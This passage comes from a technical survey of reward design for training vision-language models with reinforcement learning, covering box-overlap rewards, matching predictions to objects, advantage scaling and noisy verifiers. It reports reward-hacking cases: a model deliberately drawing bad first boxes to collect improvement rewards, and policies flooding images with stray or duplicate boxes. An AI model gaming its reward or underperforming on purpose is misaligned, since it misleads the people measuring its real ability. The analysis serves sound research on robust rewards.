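| Both binary rewards together | 86.5% |
| 1 if the box's centre is inside the reference | 87.4% |
| Gaussian, the same width for every element | 87.8% |
| Gaussian, but 0 outside the reference box | 88.4% |
| Gaussian, scaled to each element | 93.3% |

Removing the reward outside the box lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, which suggests that most of the gain came from giving credit for near misses. But the same paper lists the model's accuracy before training as 88.8%, so all three binary rewards made the model slightly worse. Point-in-box rewards have produced large gains elsewhere, including in Kang and colleagues' study. The binary runs could therefore probably have done better, and the Gaussian reward's real advantage is likely smaller than 5.9 points.

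### When a click outside the box is correct

Every reward in those two comparisons is computed as if the reference box were the only right place to click. But on real websites, a product's picture and name often open the same page, and clicking a checkbox's label ticks the checkbox.

In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters by grading each click on its result. Their program opens a page in a browser, clicks a point and records the result, such as a link that opens or a change on the page. It blocks any request that would change data on the server, so every click starts from the same state. A click is correct if it has the same result as clicking the annotated element.

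The test used three strong models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Gitea, a website for storing code, and Oscar, an online shop. Of the clicks that the box check rejected, about one in five on Gitea and about one in three on Oscar had the intended result. When a language model rewrote the instructions as ordinary requests, such as going to the admin configuration page instead of clicking a link with a given text, the shares were 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar.

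These shares sound large because they are fractions of the rejected clicks only. For one of the models, UI-Venus, the Gitea figures imply that the box check wrongly rejects about 4% of correct clicks. The errors are concentrated on pages with duplicate elements. On the 193 Gitea questions where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing, the models scored between 28.5% and 35.2% by the box check and at least 90.7% by the result of the click. A policy in training has no information about which copy the annotator chose, so the box reward for these questions is close to random.

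Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that accepts all the copies, and found no stable gain over the box reward across three training seeds and four test sets. The trained models already reached the right result on every test question whose target had an exact duplicate. Apparently, rewarding only one of the copies didn't stop them from learning what the instruction meant. It might hurt more in longer or larger runs, but for now the evidence supports fixing the benchmark first.

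In their study, changing only the random seed moved accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 by up to 2.6 points, so Kang and colleagues' gap of 0.7 points between the two point rewards is no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Boxes of the wrong size

Some systems reward only whether the centre of the predicted box falls inside the reference, so nothing in the reward keeps the box's size accurate. IoU does depend on size, but it favours slightly oversized boxes when the target's position is uncertain. Suppose a policy can predict an icon's size and vertical position exactly, but its horizontal position only to within half the icon's width either way, with every position in that range equally likely. A box of the correct width, centred in that range, has an average IoU of 0.62, compared with 0.63 for a box 20% wider and 0.57 for one 20% narrower.

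*GUI-G1* (2025) found this kind of problem in practice. With rewards based on hits or on box area, models learned to exploit the size of the box, and their localisation got worse. *GUI-G1* adds another reward term to control box size.

Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, needed tight boxes because they train a model to find parts of objects, and a slightly loose box around a mug's handle soon includes the mug. Their compactness reward is

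$$\frac{\text{overlap}}{A} - \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{A}{A^*} - 1\right)\right)$$

The first term is the share of the predicted box that lies on the target, and the second penalizes a predicted box that is larger than the reference. If a bus fills 60% of the picture, a box covering the whole image scores 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, although its IoU is 0.6.

On its own, this reward would have the opposite fault, because a one-pixel box anywhere on the target would get the full score of 1. Mehrab and colleagues combine it with an IoU reward of twice the weight. A box of the correct size then scores highest, but the combination still favours boxes that are too small over boxes that are too large. For example, at an IoU of 0.8, a box inside the target with 80% of its area scores 2.6 in total, while a box around the target with 125% of its area scores 2.15.

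The coverage term in *GUI-G²* penalizes a mismatched box much less than IoU does. A box with the right centre but twice the width and height has an IoU of 0.25 but a coverage score of 0.80.

### Rewards for improving a box

Mehrab and colleagues' model draws a first box, criticises it, and then either keeps it or draws a new one. To make the second look worthwhile, they reward the model for improving on its first answer. The obvious formula is

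$$\max\big(0,\ R_{\text{final}} - R_{\text{first}}\big)$$

where each $R$ is twice the IoU of that box. When they trained a model with this formula, the IoU of its first boxes rose for a while and then collapsed towards 0. They conclude that the model had learned to draw bad first boxes on purpose, because a worse start leaves more room for improvement.

The sums make this outcome less surprising. The model also earns $R_{\text{first}}$ and $R_{\text{final}}$ directly, and it pays a penalty equal to the drop if the final box is worse than the first. Adding everything up gives

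$$R_{\text{first}} + R_{\text{final}} + (R_{\text{final}} - R_{\text{first}}) = 2R_{\text{final}}$$

The quality of the first box cancels out of the total, so nothing stopped it from declining. This doesn't explain why it fell all the way to 0, but a penalty elsewhere in the reward may have contributed. The model loses a point if it announces a correction and then repeats the same coordinates, or announces no correction and changes them. If the first box is useless, the model can avoid this penalty by always announcing a correction and making one.

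To fix this, they added a comparison with SAM3, a separate model that finds objects from short phrases. Before training, they ran SAM3 on every question and stored its IoU. The policy now gets the improvement reward only for beating both its own first box and SAM3's. For example, if SAM3's IoU is 0.6 and the policy's final box reaches 0.8, the total reward is 2.0 when the first box has an IoU of 0 and 3.2 when it has an IoU of 0.6. A good first box therefore raises the total again, and the collapse disappeared with this change. If SAM3 finds nothing, its stored IoU is 0 and the cancellation returns, but only for that question.

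Dropping the improvement reward and rewarding the two boxes separately would be simpler. The second look seems to add little after training. When Mehrab and colleagues asked the trained model for a single answer, it scored 75.40, compared with 75.56 for the full procedure.

Bad first boxes can also come from the worked examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning. Tripathy and Krishnan trained a model to look at its own box, drawn in red on the image, and correct it twice. Their worked examples began with a randomly shifted copy of the correct box, so the model learned to start with a bad box. The problem went away when they built the examples from the model's own mistakes instead.

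They also tried a reward with six parts, covering improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, getting worse and standing still, with 15 adjustable settings. Training was unstable. The parts partly cancelled one another, and the rewards stayed noisy. They replaced it with

$$R = \text{IoU}_{\text{final}} + 0.1 \times (\text{share of the boxes that parse})$$

and training became stable. They mention the failed version only as an early experiment and give no figures for it, so it's hard to say which of the six parts caused the trouble. A long list of terms isn't always harmful. Mehrab and colleagues' full reward has even more parts, and it beat a version with only the standard localisation rewards by 75.56 to 70.32, although that comparison also changed the steps the model had to follow.

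Even with the stable reward, the corrections weren't useful. Tripathy and Krishnan's model found 79.4% of the objects with its first box but only 73.9% with its last. If somebody used the reference to pick the best of its three boxes, the figure was 82.0%.

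## Several bounding boxes: matching predictions to objects

The surveillance-camera question in Vero's training data asks for every camera in the image, and its reference answer begins with [550, 34, 570, 54] and [315, 134, 324, 141]. Suppose these are the only two cameras, and a policy outputs both boxes exactly but in the opposite order. Comparing the boxes in the order listed gives an IoU of 0 for both pairs. A verifier therefore has to match each prediction to an object before it can score the set.

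In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without this matching step to find objects in photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset. The model's score on COCO's own measure rose from 16.1 to 31.9 when the verifier matched boxes to objects, but only to 23.5 when it paired them in the order listed.

### Three ways to pair boxes

*Greedy matching* computes the IoU of every prediction with every object, accepts the pair with the highest value, removes both boxes and repeats. *Optimal one-to-one matching* picks the pairing with the highest total IoU. Programs usually find this pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, so most papers call the method Hungarian matching. The third method matches each object to its best prediction, so one prediction can match several objects.

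The methods can disagree when objects are close together. Suppose two people stand side by side, and all the boxes have the same height and are 100 pixels wide:

| IoU | Person A (30 to 130) | Person B (70 to 170) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction P (45 to 145) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Prediction Q (0 to 100) | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Greedy matching pairs P with A, which leaves Q with B, for a total IoU of 0.92. Optimal matching pairs P with B and Q with A, for a total of 1.14. If a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, greedy matching gives one matched person and optimal matching gives two. Taking the best prediction for each person uses P twice and ignores Q.

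Such cases are uncommon. *EviRover* (2026), which rewards a model for drawing boxes around differences between images, uses greedy matching on the grounds that optimal matching would rarely change the reward. Optimal matching also doesn't always produce the most pairs above the IoU threshold, because it maximizes total IoU. A pairing with IoUs of 0.90 and 0.23 has a higher total than one with 0.55 and 0.55, but only one of its pairs passes a threshold of 0.5. Setting every IoU below the threshold to 0 before matching fixes this example.

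### Scoring the whole set

Suppose there are $M$ objects and $N$ predicted boxes. Three common scores are

$$\text{Average best IoU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i\, \text{IoU}(\hat{b}_i, b_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2T}{N+M} \qquad R_{\text{TARS}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched}} \text{IoU}}{\max(N, M)}$$

where $\hat{b}_i$ is a predicted box, $b_j$ is an object's box and $T$ is the number of one-to-one matches above an IoU threshold. Sarch and colleagues use Hungarian matching with a threshold of 0.5 for Vero's IoU and F1 scoring, which they adapted from *Perception-R1*. The third formula is the detection reward in *TARS*, which matches greedily and has no threshold.

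Take an image with two objects and a policy that draws ten boxes, two of them perfect and eight around nothing. The average best IoU is 1.0, because each object has a perfect box. F1 is 4/12, or 0.33, and the TARS formula gives 2/10, or 0.2. Here are the scores for that answer and some others, with perfect boxes except in the last row:

| Answer | Average best IoU | F1 at 0.5 | TARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
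| Both objects | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both objects and eight stray boxes | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Both objects, one of them twice | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| One object only | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| One object twice, the other missed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both objects, each with an IoU of 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Average best IoU never falls when the policy adds a box, so it rewards filling the image with boxes. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise it for this in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, giving the example of a response that puts five nearly identical boxes around one object and is not penalised for the four duplicates.

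The opposite mistake is to divide by the number of predictions alone, as the basic matching reward in *Perception-R1* does. The ten-box answer then scores 0.2, but a single perfect box around the easiest object scores 1.0, however many objects the policy misses. *Perception-R1* therefore adds other terms to the reward. In a smaller experiment on COCO, adding an F1 term raised the detection score from 20.2 to 27.6, and a penalty for missed objects raised it to 28.1.

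### When an extra box pays

F1 and the TARS formula penalize stray boxes, but a guess can still raise the expected score. Suppose the policy could add one more box, with a chance $p$ of perfectly matching an object it hasn't yet found. The box raises the expected F1 if $p$ is more than half the current F1. Under the TARS formula, $p$ has to exceed the current score. At a current score of 0.8, a guess therefore needs more than a 40% chance of success under F1 and more than an 80% chance under TARS.

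With the TARS formula, however, adding an extra box doesn't lower the score while there are fewer predictions than objects, so finding one object and finding it twice both score 0.5 in the table.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a model for crowded images, uses a reward with a fixed price for each mistake:

$$R = -(\text{missed objects} + 0.3 \times \text{extra boxes})$$

Under this rule, a guess raises the expected reward if its chance of success is above 0.3/1.3, or 23%, regardless of the rest of the answer. The developers also tried F1 and a score weighted by IoU, and neither was consistently better.

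The policy gains most from guessing when its current score is low, and GRPO makes this worse. Suppose seven rollouts miss both objects, while the eighth draws 20 boxes and matches one of them by luck. The eighth rollout scores 0.09 under F1 and 0.05 under the TARS formula, but its advantage is +2.65 under both. Strict scores can therefore still reinforce flooding on images the policy can't yet handle.

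*EviRover* sets its matching threshold below the 0.5 used for evaluation, so that rough boxes get some reward. This alone would also encourage the model to add extra rough boxes, so *EviRover* raises each matched IoU to a power. With a power of 2, for example, an IoU of 0.3 counts as only 0.09.

### One prediction for two objects

*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) takes the best prediction for each object, but then combines the IoUs in an F1-style score, $2\sum \text{IoU}/(N+M)$, so stray boxes lower the score. The ten-box answer scores 0.33, as it does under ordinary F1.

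One prediction can still count twice. In the example with two people, a single box halfway between them has an IoU of 0.67 with each, so it scores $2 \times 1.33/3 = 0.89$. Two separate boxes with IoUs of 0.85 score only 0.85, so the policy scores higher by drawing the single box. One-to-one matching would give that box 0.44. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroundAnything* that a best-box score of this kind isn't a true F1, and they add a stricter reward that penalizes duplicate and oversized boxes.

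Jiang, Huo and colleagues' model improved despite this weakness. On COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, reinforcement learning raised precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) from 70.1% to 76.3% and recall (the share of objects found) from 66.4% to 68.1%. At a threshold of 0.95, F1 rose only from 15.8% to 15.9%. The training seems to have taught the model how many boxes to draw more than where to put their edges.

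That fits their explanation of why the model drew duplicates. During supervised training, the model is always given the correct boxes so far and predicts the next piece of a reference list of fixed length. It never has to continue from its own mistakes or determine when to stop.

### Flooding under an average-precision reward

The usual benchmark score for object detection is *average precision* (AP). A program sorts the predicted boxes by confidence, goes down the list and averages the precision measured at each box that matches a new object. The mean over categories is mAP, and COCO also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

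AP suits detectors that attach a confidence to each box. A language model usually gives none, so all its boxes tie. If the program breaks ties by list order, the ten-box answer has an AP of 1.0 when the two perfect boxes come first and at most 0.2 when they come last. Stray boxes don't lower AP if they come after every object has been found.

*VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used AP as a reward, and the policy learned to predict too many boxes. Each training prompt listed things to find, including one to three descriptions taken from other images. COCO's official scoring code skips any category that isn't in the image's reference, so a box for an absent object did not lower the reward. The policy learned to predict boxes for everything in the prompt, and some of its answers repeated the same box many times.

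Their remedy multiplies mAP by a length penalty:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{M}{N}\right) \times \text{mAP}$$

This reduces the ten-box answer from 1.0 to 0.2, even with the perfect boxes first. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward and tested it on COCO images and on OVDEval, a benchmark of more varied descriptions:

| Reward | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
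| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| AP at an IoU of 0.5 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the length penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training on mAP made mAP worse. The test prompts named all 80 COCO categories and the test scoring included all of them, so boxes that had been free in training now counted as errors. Recall didn't rise either, which means that the extra boxes weren't even finding more objects. (The paper's text gives the last precision figure as 57.6, which would make the gain over the untrained model small. The improvement in mAP doesn't depend on which figure is right.)

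The penalty counts boxes without checking their categories, so it only partly closes the loophole. If an image has two objects and the policy finds one, it can still add a box for an absent category without being penalized. Scoring every category in the prompt would close the loophole directly, and a length penalty could then handle duplicates.

*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), a post by the same team on Hugging Face's website, describes other attempts. A custom reward based on greedy matching, missed objects and false alarms gave an mAP of 27.5, compared with 27.4 for the AP reward. Adding a reward for keeping correct responses short raised mAP to 29.3, and precision rose from 71.3% to 77.0%. Controlling output length seems to have mattered more than the choice between those two box scores, although the post doesn't report repeat runs.

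### Flooding in documents

Lu and colleagues' model answers questions about documents and draws boxes around its evidence as it reasons. The answer makes up 80% of the reward and the boxes 20%. On each page, the verifier applies Hungarian matching and computes

$$R_{\text{box}} = \text{share of matched pairs with IoU above } 0.5 \;-\; \frac{|N - M|}{N}$$

For the ten-box answer, this gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Training with and without the second term gave these results:

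| Training | TRIG, overlap | BBox-DocVQA, overlap | BBox-DocVQA, answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.9 | 48.3 | 69.0% |
| With the length penalty | 46.4 | 51.2 | 76.0% |
| Without it | 10.5 | 72.0 | 34.6% |

Without the penalty, the model drew large numbers of similar boxes. TRIG compares the whole area that the predictions cover with the area of the reference, so the model's score there collapsed. BBox-DocVQA's overlap score measures only recall, so it did not penalize the extra boxes, and the model scored higher than every model in the paper's main comparison, including Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 60.2.

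The verifier still used one-to-one matching in the broken run. Matching prevents duplicate boxes from earning credit, but unmatched boxes don't lower the score unless it counts them.

The fall in answer accuracy is harder to explain. Some responses became so long that they never reached an answer, even though the answer counted four times as much as the boxes in the reward. At the test accuracies in the table, the model trained with the penalty would get 0.61 from its answers alone, while the flooding model would get at most 0.48 in total, even with full marks for its boxes. Flooding was therefore a bad way to maximize the total reward, but GRPO may still have led the policy to flooding, because the boxes alone determined the advantages whenever all the rollouts in a group got the same reward for their answers.

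Lu and colleagues' penalty also has a flaw, because it divides by the number of predictions. If there are two objects and the policy draws one perfect box, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. Adding a stray box anywhere on the page raises it to 0.5. This gives the policy an incentive to add boxes until the count matches its estimate of the number of objects. Dividing by the larger of $N$ and $M$, as *TARS* does, would give 0.5 in both cases.

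### Images with nothing to find

If none of the requested objects is in the image, the correct answer is an empty list. All three main scores then divide zero by zero. If the code catches the error and returns 0, a correct empty answer gets the same score as ten stray boxes, so the policy can't learn to return an empty list for such images.

The fix is a special case that returns 1 when both sets are empty and 0 when only the reference set is empty. The parser needs a special case too, because Shen and colleagues prompt the policy to reply "None" if there are no targets, and "None" isn't a valid JSON list. The reward in *Falcon Perception-HD* needs no special case for scoring. It gives 0 for a correct empty answer, −0.3 for one stray box and −3 for ten, so the penalty also grows with the number of stray boxes.

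An empty reference can also mean that nobody labelled the object. Yu, Fan and colleagues therefore check whether the annotation covered the question before they treat an empty result as proof that the object is absent.

False alarms can rise even while other scores improve. *VIEScore2* (2026) trains a model to mark flaws in images, and scores it on grid cells instead of matched boxes. After GRPO, the model's F1 for visual artifacts rose slightly, from 0.488 to 0.493. But it also marked flaws in 85 of 115 clean images from one test set, up from 63 before GRPO. Detecting this increase requires a test set that includes images without flaws.

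### Boxes with labels

Detection questions often ask for a class label with each box. In *TARS*, a prediction can match an object only if their labels are identical after lowercasing and removing separators. If the reference label is "seagull" and the policy draws a perfect box labelled "gull", the box scores 0. It also counts as an extra box, so the text verifier's false negative lowers the score for the rest of the set.

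In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find insect pests and identify their species, and the reference label is *Toxoptera citricidus*. Two of the models put the box in the right place but labelled it "aphids", a more common class in the dataset. *Toxoptera citricidus* is a species of aphid, so the label was true but not specific enough. Rejecting it is reasonable when the question asks for the species, but it means that a policy that locates an aphid precisely and labels it as an aphid gets no more reward than one that detects nothing.

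*Artemis* (2025) uses a more lenient base reward that averages three terms, for overlap, label and F1, so a perfect box with the wrong label still gets two-thirds of the score. This gives some credit for finding the object, but it also gives most of the reward to a policy that can't tell species apart.

The score can depend on whether the verifier checks labels before or after matching. Suppose a policy draws two boxes around one seagull, labelled "eagle" with an IoU of 0.90 and "seagull" with an IoU of 0.85. Jiang, Huo and colleagues' verifier first picks the box with the highest IoU and then checks its label, so the answer scores 0. *TARS* checks the labels first, matches the "seagull" box and gives 0.85/2, or about 0.43.

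The policy can also hedge by repeating a box under several labels, just as it can list several words in a text answer. For a single object, the TARS formula divides the credit by the number of labels, so listing several labels never scores higher on average than giving only the most likely one. F1 still leaves some incentive to hedge, as word-overlap F1 does for text.

The results in *TARS* are only weak evidence of how well its box score works. Every reinforcement learning run in the comparisons below used that score, so they can't show whether plain F1 as the reward would have done as well. On IP102, the dataset of insect pests, supervised training gave an F1 of 48.9%. Plain GRPO with the box reward raised this to 49.8%, and the paper's main method, which gives extra weight to rare and poorly recognised classes, raised it to 50.7%. From three other supervised starting points, plain GRPO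 changed F1 by between −1.0 and +0.9 points. Plain GRPO showed no sign of flooding in the main comparison, where it raised precision from 49.8% to 51.4% and recall from 50.0% to 50.9%.

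## How scores and scoring errors shape the trained model

When one training run mixes answer types, their scores go into the same update, but a score difference of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for each type. The verifiers also make different mistakes, and some do far more damage than others that are just as common.

### Binary and graded rewards in one run

GRPO divides advantages by the spread of each group's rewards, so a box that is slightly better than the others in its group can get more reinforcement than a correct number. The best of four boxes with IoUs of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 gets an advantage of +1.34. If two of four rollouts get a number question right, each of the two gets +1.

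For any graded reward, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes the squared advantages sum to the number of rollouts, as long as the rewards are not all equal. Each such group therefore carries the same total weight, however small the differences between its rewards.

Ties shift the balance further toward box questions, because IoU scores almost never tie and binary scores often do. Suppose a batch has 50 box questions and 50 number questions, with eight rollouts each, and the policy gets the number questions right 5% of the time. About two-thirds of the number groups will tie, so only about 17 number questions will provide a training signal, compared with nearly all 50 box questions.

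Under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the correct number gets +0.5, about 33 times the +0.015 that the best of the four close boxes gets. This is reasonable if a difference of 0.01 in IoU is within the annotator's error, but it also means boxes have little influence once the policy draws them fairly well. *OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains one model on many image and video tasks, argues that all-or-nothing rewards, such as those for mathematics, then dominate training. *GoLongRL* (2026) raises the same concern for text tasks that mix exact match with F1 and other graded scores.

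Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a task's maximum reward also affects how large its advantages can be. *OneThinker*'s accuracy reward for outlining an object in an image adds a box's IoU to two scores for points, so it can reach 3. Under Dr. GRPO, that task could produce advantages three times as large as those from a task scored from 0 to 1.

Both papers also object that GRPO gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. For binary rewards, this is true only in comparison with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. By Bay and Yearick's formula, GRPO multiplies the update by 0.33 when one of eight rollouts succeeds and by 0.5 when four do, so the question of medium difficulty still gets about 1.5 times as much weight. Without the division, the multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25, and the ratio rises to about 2.3.

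### A separate divisor for each task

Feng and colleagues' method, EMA-GRPO, divides by a standard deviation that belongs to the task instead of the group. For each task, it keeps running averages of the reward and the squared reward:

$$m_1 \leftarrow 0.99\,m_1 + 0.01\,\operatorname{mean}(R) \qquad m_2 \leftarrow 0.99\,m_2 + 0.01\,\operatorname{mean}(R^2)$$

The means here cover all of the task's rollouts in the current batch. The advantage still subtracts the group's own mean:

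$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\sqrt{m_2 - m_1^2}}$$

Suppose the running standard deviation is 0.5 for number questions and 0.25 for boxes. The best rollout in a group of four then gets these advantages:

| Rewards in the group | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers: 0, 0, 1, 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Boxes: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | +1.34 | +0.30 | +1.20 |
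| Boxes: 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | +1.34 | +0.015 | +0.06 |

Large differences between boxes now count about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong number, and tiny ones stay tiny.

The method doesn't guarantee equal weight for every task, though, because its divisor also includes differences between questions. If boxes for buses always score about 0.9 and boxes for distant road signs about 0.1, the box task has a large standard deviation even when the rollouts for any one question barely differ. Dividing by that standard deviation shrinks all of the task's advantages.

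*Embodied-R1.5* (2026), a model for robots, avoids running averages because they become unstable for tasks with little data. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. But dividing every advantage in a mixed batch by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so the correct number would still outweigh the close box by 33 to 1. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) argues that all of these methods only shift and rescale rewards, and proposes mapping the rewards' ranks to a fixed distribution instead.

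To test EMA-GRPO, Feng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked examples and trained it with each of the three methods. The scores are averages over several benchmarks for most tasks:

| Training | Question answering | Boxes in images | Time spans in videos | Boxes and time spans | Tracking | Outlining objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
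| Worked examples only | 67.0 | 87.8 | 31.8 | 27.1 | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| Then GRPO | 67.2 | 86.5 | 46.9 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
| Then Dr. GRPO | 67.6 | 88.2 | 46.3 | 34.0 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| Then EMA-GRPO | 69.8 | 89.2 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 73.0 | 64.2 |

EMA-GRPO scores highest in every column, but the other two rows fit the explanation less well. Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO on boxes in images and on tracking, where the reward is an average IoU. It should have done worse on both if removing the division let mathematics outweigh boxes in training. GRPO's score for boxes in images fell 1.3 points below its level before reinforcement learning, perhaps because GRPO magnified annotation errors. The drop may also be chance, since the comparison gives only one result for each method.

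Plain GRPO doesn't always suffer from mixing. *One RL to See Them All* compared a mixed run with specialist runs of the same length. After 60 steps, the mixed run scored 38.6 on photographs with several objects, against 37.4 for training on perception tasks alone. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, it scored 71.4, against 71.7 for training on reasoning alone. The mixed run had less practice at each kind of task, so the imbalance can't have cost it much. (Its rising IoU threshold also makes box groups tie more often than plain IoU would.)

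### How random errors shrink the signal

Accurate scores can still have a scale problem. When scores are wrong, the effect on training depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a binary verifier accepts a fraction $\rho_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho_-$ of correct ones. Correct answers then score $1-\rho_-$ on average, and wrong ones score $\rho_+$. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the average score for the question is

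$$q = p(1-\rho_-) + (1-p)\rho_+ = \rho_+ + Jp \qquad \text{where } J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

Subtracting this average leaves $J(1-p)$ for correct answers and $-Jp$ for wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, these values would be $1-p$ and $-p$, so random errors multiply the expected signal by $J$.

Suppose the policy is right 25% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones. Then $J = 0.6$, and a correct answer gets +0.45 on average, instead of the +0.75 it would get with a perfect verifier. If the verifier accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, $J = 0$ and the policy has nothing to learn from. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

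GRPO's division adds another factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

In the example, this gap is 1.39, compared with 2.31 for a perfect verifier. Swapping the two error rates leaves $J$ at 0.6 but lowers the gap to 1.21. When the policy is right less than half the time, false positives move the average score closer to one half, which increases the spread that GRPO divides by. False negatives have this effect when the policy is right more than half the time.

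Rad and colleagues then model the share of wrong answers, $b$, over the course of training, with $\eta$ for the learning rate:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

If $J$ is positive, $b$ falls towards 0 however noisy the verifier is, so noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Late in training, for example, halving the remaining errors multiplies the total number of training steps by about 1.4 with a perfect verifier, and by 2 with one that randomly rejects some correct answers.

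They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while flipping verdicts at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi also report that at $J = 0.3$, accuracy in these runs was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise. The formula for the gap predicts this order for a policy that is usually wrong.

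The analysis assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, that they occur independently across rollouts, and that the policy sometimes gets the question right. The prediction that noise only delays learning also assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from an earlier model. With such a penalty, the policy converges to an accuracy that depends on $J$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also concludes that noise leads to a worse final policy. Real verifiers' errors are often not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on rollouts in the same group of eight, although question difficulty may explain some of this.

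### Training with 40% of rewards flipped

A well-known result suggests that models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed every reward, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With 40% of questions reversed, the model improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards and failed to learn with 50% of questions reversed.

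The formula for $J$ predicts this pattern. Reversing 40% of the rewards makes $J = 0.2$, which is small but positive, and reversing 50% makes it 0.

Lv and colleagues argue that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. In another run, they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model peaked at 70.2% before its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. Much of the climb from 5% therefore probably came from abilities the model already had, which almost any encouragement to reason step by step would bring out.

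The benchmark may also make noisy rewards look more effective than they are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) studied a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score also rises under random rewards. It attributes the rise mainly to the model having seen the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and reversed rewards made performance collapse quickly.

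Other models tolerate less noise. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-2.5-3B still learned with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, though more slowly, while the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0 at 30%. $J$ is still 0.4 at that point, so the theory predicts only slower learning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with milder noise and found no clear drop in performance. The model's best validation reward was 0.643 with 20% noise and 0.658 with none, from one run of each.

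*Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests that whether spurious rewards help depends on how well a model already handles the task. Llama gained nothing from them in mathematics, but it improved on some simpler logic tasks even when the rewards were random. On hard logic puzzles, neither Llama nor Qwen gained anything.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is worse to flip the scores of all responses to a question or of single responses. Lv and colleagues flipped scores for whole questions because they expected scattered flips only to slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Gupta and Joshi report the opposite. Flipping all the scores for up to 15% of questions kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the scores of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

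The training algorithm may explain the difference. If all eight of GRPO's rollouts for a question are wrong and every reward is flipped, the rewards still tie and every advantage is zero. If only one reward is flipped, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. At a flip rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flip. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so a single flip doesn't have this effect.

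A wrong reference answer is a different kind of error because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced references with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the references were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new questions. Wrong references reduce the gains even for models that tolerate them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, wrong references of this kind lowered scores by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

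### Planting errors in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested verifier errors that a policy can learn to exploit, unlike random flips. Their task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so they could add one known fault to the verifier and still measure the policy's true accuracy throughout training.

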